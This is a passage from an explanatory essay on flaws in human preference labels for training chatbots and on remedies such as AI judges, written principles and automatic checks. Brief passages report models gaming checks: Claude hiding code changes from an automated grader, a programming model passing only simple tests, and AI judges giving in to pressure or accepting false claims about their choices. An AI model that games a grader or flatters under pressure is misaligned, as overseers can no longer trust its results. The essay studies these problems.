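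Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. In each model, they identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy, confirmed that strengthening or weakening it changed the model's behaviour, and measured how strongly each dataset triggered it. In two of the three families, example answers triggered it about as strongly on average as preference data did, but there were far more of them, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family consisted of example answers. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove causation. Human judgements could also still be partly responsible, because developers often take example answers from existing chatbots. If preference training had made those chatbots agreeable, a new model could pick up the raters' bias by imitating them, before any preference training of its own.

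## Better questions, AI judges and checkable answers as replacements

Stronger optimisation magnifies flaws in the labels, so developers can try to collect better labels or find a training signal that doesn't come from raters. The first section listed four premises: the rater has a preference, her judgement follows it, the label records that judgement, and the remaining errors are random. Each remedy fixes problems with some of these premises but still relies on others.

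| Remedy | What it can repair | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions, "no preference" and "both are bad" options | Labels from people with no view, and forced choices between bad answers (premises 1 and 3) | Raters know when they have no view, and judge well when they have one |
| Expert or AI-assisted raters | Mistakes from lack of knowledge or time (premise 2) | Experts share a standard, and the assistance doesn't mislead |
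| Training raters to answer as the formula expects | A mismatch between raters and formula (premise 4) | Raters know what they want and can recognise it |
| AI judges | Fatigue, haste and some random error (premises 2 and 4) | The judge's choices match what people want |
| Written principles | Vague questions (premise 3) | The authors chose well, and whoever applies the principles reads them as intended |
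| Automatic checks | All four, since there is no rater | People want whatever passes the check |

### Asking people better questions

The easiest change is to let raters say that they have no preference, which keeps arbitrary choices out of the data. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that preference datasets rarely offer this option, because the answer seems uninformative. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option changed the answers dramatically.

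In the third section's example, 60% of the raters with a settled view preferred answer A, but B won because 55% of the other raters, who made up 70% of the total, picked it. If half of the raters without a settled view click "no preference" instead, A wins with 52% of the remaining labels. This option helps only to the extent that people recognise they have no view, and some of Wu's participants confidently defended an answer they had just rejected.

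A vote for "both are bad" is harder to use, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding a third answer, such as a refusal, can help. If two replies give tips to a would-be burglar, a rater who dislikes both can rank the refusal above each of them, which produces two ordinary labels.

Asking several people about the same pair gives a rough measure of how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement between raters to measure preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair. Its reward model was 3 percentage points more accurate on RewardBench than a Bradley-Terry model, and it matched that model's final accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs. Response time, which is very easy to record, didn't help. But using fewer pairs can still require more labels, since 70 pairs with four raters each need 280 labels, while 100 pairs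 with one rater each need 100. The method also gives the most weight to labels that everyone agrees on, including those where everyone made the same mistake.

Expert or assisted raters address the second premise. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) measured the benefit of assistance by relabelling comparisons that people had already verified. On tasks with objective answers, people working without AI tools matched 81% of the verified labels, and AI labelling guided by people matched 87%. On other tasks, the figures were 76% and 77%. Adding relevant examples for each case raised agreement to 93% on objective tasks and 84% on the others, while AI alone reached 75% and 63%. So assistance seems to help most where there are facts to look up. But the project's own annotators had verified the reference labels, so some of the agreement may reflect a shared procedure rather than greater accuracy.

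Assistance can also sway people. For *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbots, people first labelled conversations on their own. Where they disagreed with an AI judge, they then saw its label and reasoning, and they accepted many of the labels they had disagreed with. They may have noticed something they had missed, or the AI may simply have persuaded them. The paper warns against treating the second round as independent agreement. Wen and colleagues' reading experiment supports that caution, because a model's arguments led people to approve wrong answers.

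Wu recommends a slower process in which raters commit to explicit criteria before choosing. Wu also recommends tournaments that check whether a person's choices are consistent with one another, but tested neither idea. The closest evidence is the lottery experiment in the second section, where many people revised choices that broke a rule they had endorsed, but choosing between lotteries is very different from judging a chatbot's advice.

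### Training raters to fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change raters' answers to suit the learning method, rather than adapting the method to the rater as the approaches in the sixth section do.

People compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple game. Each move lost a point, coins earned points, and reaching the goal earned 50. The usual formula for such tasks assumes that people favour the route that scored more points. They might instead favour the route whose decisions gave up fewer points compared with the best possible play. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win, for example, is good by the first standard but bad by the second. A learning method based on the wrong standard will draw the wrong conclusions from people's choices.

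| What the researchers did | People per group | Moved people towards points scored? | Moved people towards good decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant figure for each route | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to work out the figure | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them, then switched to another game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

The last experiment replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Rewording the question requires no extra resources, but its effect is hard to control. In a version of the game with random events, asking which path people would "prefer to start with" moved them significantly towards a standard the researchers hadn't intended.

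Training also had drawbacks. People who worked out the decision-based figure and then learned a new game reported more difficulty focusing, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the work exhausted them. A better fit between raters and formula didn't always produce better learning. The system recovered the game's goals less well from people trained to judge by points scored than from untrained people, which the researchers attribute to a limitation of the points-based formula. In the new game, even untrained people fitted the decision-based formula better than trained people fitted the points-based one, so changing the formula would have been easier than training people.

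Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express what they want without changing what they want. They could separate the two because they had taught all participants the scoring rules, which gave them the same known goal. Chatbot raters bring their own goals, and telling them how to judge "helpfulness" could replace their standards instead of clarifying them. The approach also matters less for ordinary chatbot training, where raters judge single replies and the different formulas make nearly the same predictions, but it may become more useful for agents that take many steps.

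Raters sometimes depart from the formula on purpose. The same paper cites research in which people who thought their answers would train an AI system overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes measuring how closely raters follow the assumed formula and giving them incentives to follow it. That could discourage careless or strategic answers, but a rater who is consistently misled by confident prose can still fit the formula very well.

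### Better data or a better algorithm

Developers also have to divide their effort between better labels and better algorithms. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, an early controlled comparison, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and varied one part of preference training at a time. They measured the results on 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

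Before preference training, the model averaged 56.8. Training it with DPO on each of 14 datasets produced averages from 51.5 to 61.0. On five of those datasets, PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF, scored 0.7 points higher on average than DPO. Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters added another 0.6 points, with a clear gain in mathematics and little change elsewhere. The data therefore mattered most, although the comparison exaggerates the difference because it included 14 datasets, some of them poor, and only two algorithms.

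How people or models produced the labels mattered more than their number. HelpSteer has about 9,300 comparisons, built from separate ratings of qualities such as helpfulness. It scored 58.0, about the same as HH-RLHF (58.1), which has about 158,500 overall choices. The best dataset, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's ratings of several qualities, and averaging those worked slightly better than using GPT-4's single overall score. This fits the earlier suggestion that "helpful" combines several questions that are better asked separately.

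AI-labelled datasets generally beat human-labelled ones, but their prompts and answers also differed. AlpacaFarm allows a closer comparison because it has one set of labels from humans and another from GPT-4. Training on the human labels gave an average score of 56.2, compared with 56.9 for the GPT-4 labels, which were twice as numerous. Neither score was much different from the starting model's, so this is little evidence that either kind of judge is better.

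These gains don't measure closeness to true preferences. Training on votes by Chatbot Arena users produced the lowest average score, largely because the safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that these volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. If true preferences are whatever people choose, the lowest-scoring model might reflect its raters best. The benchmarks measure qualities that their designers consider important, and two of the 11 use GPT-4 models as judges, which may favour a model trained on GPT-4's ratings.

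Even a reward model's test scores don't reliably predict how well the finished chatbot will perform. Adding more datasets to the 13-billion-parameter reward model's training raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but lowered the resulting chatbot's average score from 62.2 to 61.6. The 3-point gain in the *ResponseRank* experiment might therefore make no difference to users.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, help to explain why the data has so much influence. For a given prompt, let $\pi_w(y)$ be how often answer $y$ appears among the chosen answers and $\pi_l(y)$ how often it appears among the rejected ones. If the two kinds of answer are independent draws, the ideal model after DPO gives answer $y$ with probability

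$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{k},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $k$ the optimisation strength, as before. This holds whether or not raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If the rejected answers come from the starting model and $k = 1$, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and the model simply learns to imitate the chosen answers. If 62% of the chosen answers flatter the user, so will 62% of the trained model's.

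In their experiments, improving the chosen answers consistently improved the trained model, while changing the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. A developer could therefore improve a model considerably by having a stronger system write the answers, even if people judged them no better than before. Ivison and colleagues found that picking the right answer from each pair mattered more than the overall quality of the answers. Both results could be true despite the apparent conflict, because careful picking is one way to improve the chosen answers.

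Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used a reward model to check five public datasets. In four of them, the reward model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs. The fifth contained only programming tasks, where mistakes may be easier to see. They then combined the five datasets and filtered out pairs that looked noisy or redundant. The result beat the best single dataset on key benchmarks with 30% fewer pairs. That gain in efficiency is useful, but the filter, like those in the sixth section, can discard labels from raters who avoided a common bias.

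### AI judges

In training with AI feedback, a language model replaces the human rater. It reads a request, two answers and instructions on how to judge them, and its choice becomes the label. This is cheap and fast, and it avoids rater fatigue. Wu tested fifteen models from eight providers to see whether such a judge has anything like a settled preference.

Each model compared two answers and explained its choice. The experimenter then thanked it for choosing the answer it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine of the fifteen models almost always objected, accepting the false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 called one answer "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised the same answer as "focused, clear, and relevant" after being told it had chosen that one.

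In another condition, the experimenter described the model's choice correctly but pressed the model to change it. The median model did so 91.4% of the time. Wu excluded two models from this result because of a flaw in how the test treated them. The figure isn't comparable to the 91% of swaps that Wu's human participants missed, because those participants didn't notice they were reading the wrong answer, whereas the models were told their actual choice and still changed it.

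The models didn't need a stable preference to notice the false statement either, because their earlier explanations were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models choose without explaining, four of them accepted false statements significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still noticed the false statements almost every time, perhaps by rereading the two answers. Models were also more likely to accept a false statement when their original preference was weak, which suggests that close calls are as unstable for AI judges as for people.

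These results don't show how many AI labels are wrong, because nobody argues with the judge in normal use and the fifteen models included small and now dated ones such as GPT-4o-mini. The result under pressure is more worrying when a judge assesses a conversation in which the user insists on a mistake, since the judge may be as likely to give in as the chatbot was.

AI judges make systematic errors too. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), an AI judge agreed with human labels 63.0% of the time when the human-preferred answer came first and 69.3% when it came second. A developer can cancel this bias by asking the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, which is far cheaper with a model than with people. Wu describes another fault, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months until people inspected the data by hand. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred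 answer in nearly half of the examples.

### How AI judges inherit human errors

A judge trained on human writing and preference labels may share people's weaknesses. Developers can reinforce those weaknesses because they usually choose the judge that agrees most with human labels. Suppose raters see 100 pairs of answers, each with one true answer and one confident false one, and they prefer the false answer in 70 pairs. A judge that always picks the true answer would agree with the raters on 30 pairs, and one that always picks the false answer would agree on 70, so the developer would choose the judge that is always wrong.

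*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in chatbots, validates its AI judge in the usual way, by comparing it with human annotators. The judge agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. This is good evidence that the judge could stand in for an annotator on this task, but it can't show that the annotators were right.

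The result of validating an AI judge also depends on who does the labelling. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated with those of three experts at 0.43 to 0.61, but with those of five crowdworkers at only 0.03 to 0.07. The crowdworkers' combined scores were reliable, so they weren't answering at random. The experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did, and making the judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap. A developer who reports only that a judge "agrees with humans" leaves out the most important detail, which is which humans it agrees with. The figures don't show which group was right. Experts may notice more errors, but they may also care about qualities that ordinary readers don't.

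Forced choices also cause a problem because more than one rating of an answer can be reasonable, as Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Suppose people think a borderline comment could reasonably be rated either toxic or not toxic, and pick "not toxic" 80% of the time when they have to choose. One AI judge also considers both ratings reasonable but picks "toxic" 80% of the time. Another considers only "not toxic" reasonable. The first judge agrees with a randomly chosen person only 32% of the time and the second 80%, even though the first accepted both ratings, as people did.

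Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The judge they selected with standard validation performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for several reasonable ratings. They recommend letting raters mark every rating they consider reasonable. This corrects the third premise in the validation data, but if raters consider a confident falsehood reasonable, a judge chosen to match them will probably rate it the same way.

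An AI judge can still correct human errors if it knows something that raters don't, as the judge of cognitive biases in the sixth section did. But researchers would have only more human judgements to check its verdict against if it judged the tone of a reply to the café owner.

### Written principles and rubrics

Developers can also write down what a good answer should do, then train a model to follow that text or have an AI judge apply it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and states that it "plays a crucial role in our training process". Its listed authors include several Claude models as well as Anthropic staff.

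People who write principles for an AI system can take months, consult experts and consider how one rule affects another, so they are more likely to have a settled and informed view than a rater quickly comparing two replies. Anyone can also read and criticise a published principle, which is impossible for a preference learned by a reward model. However, the principles state what their writers think an AI system should do. Treating them as a record of what people want requires a further argument, such as that the writers consulted users or that users would accept the principles on reflection.

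Somebody also has to interpret the principles, so the writers' judgement is only part of the process. A principle that a chatbot should be honest and kind doesn't specify how bluntly it should tell the café owner about the rent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* as showing that raters have considerable freedom in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and often use it differently. That paper treats reward models and language models as annotators too, so that researchers can compare how they and people apply the same principles. Detailed rubrics narrow this freedom but don't eliminate it. The three psychiatrists in the fifth section used written descriptions of every score and still disagreed about what counted as stating an AI's limits.

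Anthropic (2026) gives an example of a rubric on its Transparency Hub, which summarises tests of its models. To measure political even-handedness, Anthropic gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing viewpoints. Another Claude model checks whether the two answers have similar depth and quality, whether they acknowledge other views and whether the model refuses. With no added instructions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% on similar depth and quality, up from 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 5, but acknowledged other views slightly less often (41.4%, down from 45.7%). Whether the newer model is fairer overall depends on how much each criterion should count, which a person still has to decide, although clear criteria make that decision visible.

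### Answers a computer can check

For some tasks, developers don't need a judge. A program can run a model's code against a set of tests, compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or verify each step of a formal proof. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that pass. With no rater, flattery, confidence and length earn no reward unless they help the answer pass. More computing power also becomes an advantage, because a better optimiser finds more answers that really pass.

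Checkable answers still rest on the assumption that passing the check is what people want. Wen and colleagues' programming model, for example, learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed more thorough ones. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the theorem the mathematician had in mind. A model can also interfere with the check. Anthropic reports that during some training exercises, Claude hid code changes from the automated grader so that its work would pass. When Anthropic later asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to summarise records of those sessions, it mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time. This is reassuring about its honesty afterwards but doesn't make the check more reliable.

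These failures have a different remedy from errors in preference data. A developer can write more tests, protect the grader, and often check whether a program works without asking anyone how good it looks. With effort, developers can therefore make passing the tests a more reliable sign that code works.

Kazeev and Phan want to extend this approach to advice. They would judge forecasts by how well their probabilities match what happens, and business plans by success measures that the developer sets in advance. They accept that someone has to choose which outcome counts. Educational advice, for example, could aim at higher earnings, more autonomy or a more cohesive society. They let the user's goal decide, and they treat disputes about goals as legitimate disagreements over values.

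This reduces how much the developer needs to learn from people. The café owner only has to say what she hopes to achieve, and no longer has to recognise which comments are sound. But she may not have a settled goal, or may describe it poorly. If she says she wants the café to survive, a system that measures survival could recommend work she hates. The first three premises then apply to her account of her goals instead of her choice between replies. She may well find it easier to report her goals than to judge the merits of two business analyses, but developers would still need to test that.

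Training on checkable tasks can also affect behaviour that the checks don't measure. In Yang and colleagues' comparison in the previous section, for example, it made OLMo echo users' opinions more often. A developer who replaces preference data with automatic checks would still need a way to decide whether such behaviour is acceptable and how to change it.

### Is human feedback becoming less central?

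If developers increasingly use AI judges, written principles and automatic checks, problems with human labels may matter less each year. Ghafouri and colleagues raise this objection to their own argument and accept that it could be right. They reply that preference data remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, and that human judgements determine what counts as acceptable even for models trained mainly to reason.

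The companies' documents support part of this reply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, states that the company uses crowd workers, through data platforms, for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". In October, Anthropic said it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 toward the values in its constitution, with data that may include users' feedback. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data, example answers and reinforcement learning data among the material used after the initial training on text, images and other media.

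These statements show that developers still collect human preferences, but not how many they collect or how much those preferences influence the models. A company could be using a million comparisons to shape a model's whole character, or a few thousand to adjust its tone. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores companies on openness, marked Google's methods of acquiring data as "not disclosed" in December 2025, partly because Google gave examples without saying whether the list was complete. Without figures over time, outsiders can't tell whether the role of human preferences is shrinking.

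The objection is strongest for mathematics and programming, where a check can often replace the rater and work better. It is weaker for advice, emotional support and politics, where developers mostly replace a rater's choice with an AI judge's choice or a principle someone wrote. Anyone who claims that the resulting model does what people want still needs evidence about people, and usually gets it by asking them. Each human label can also matter more when there are fewer of them. If a developer uses 1,000 human ratings to select a judge that then labels a million pairs, a bias shared by those raters can affect all million labels.
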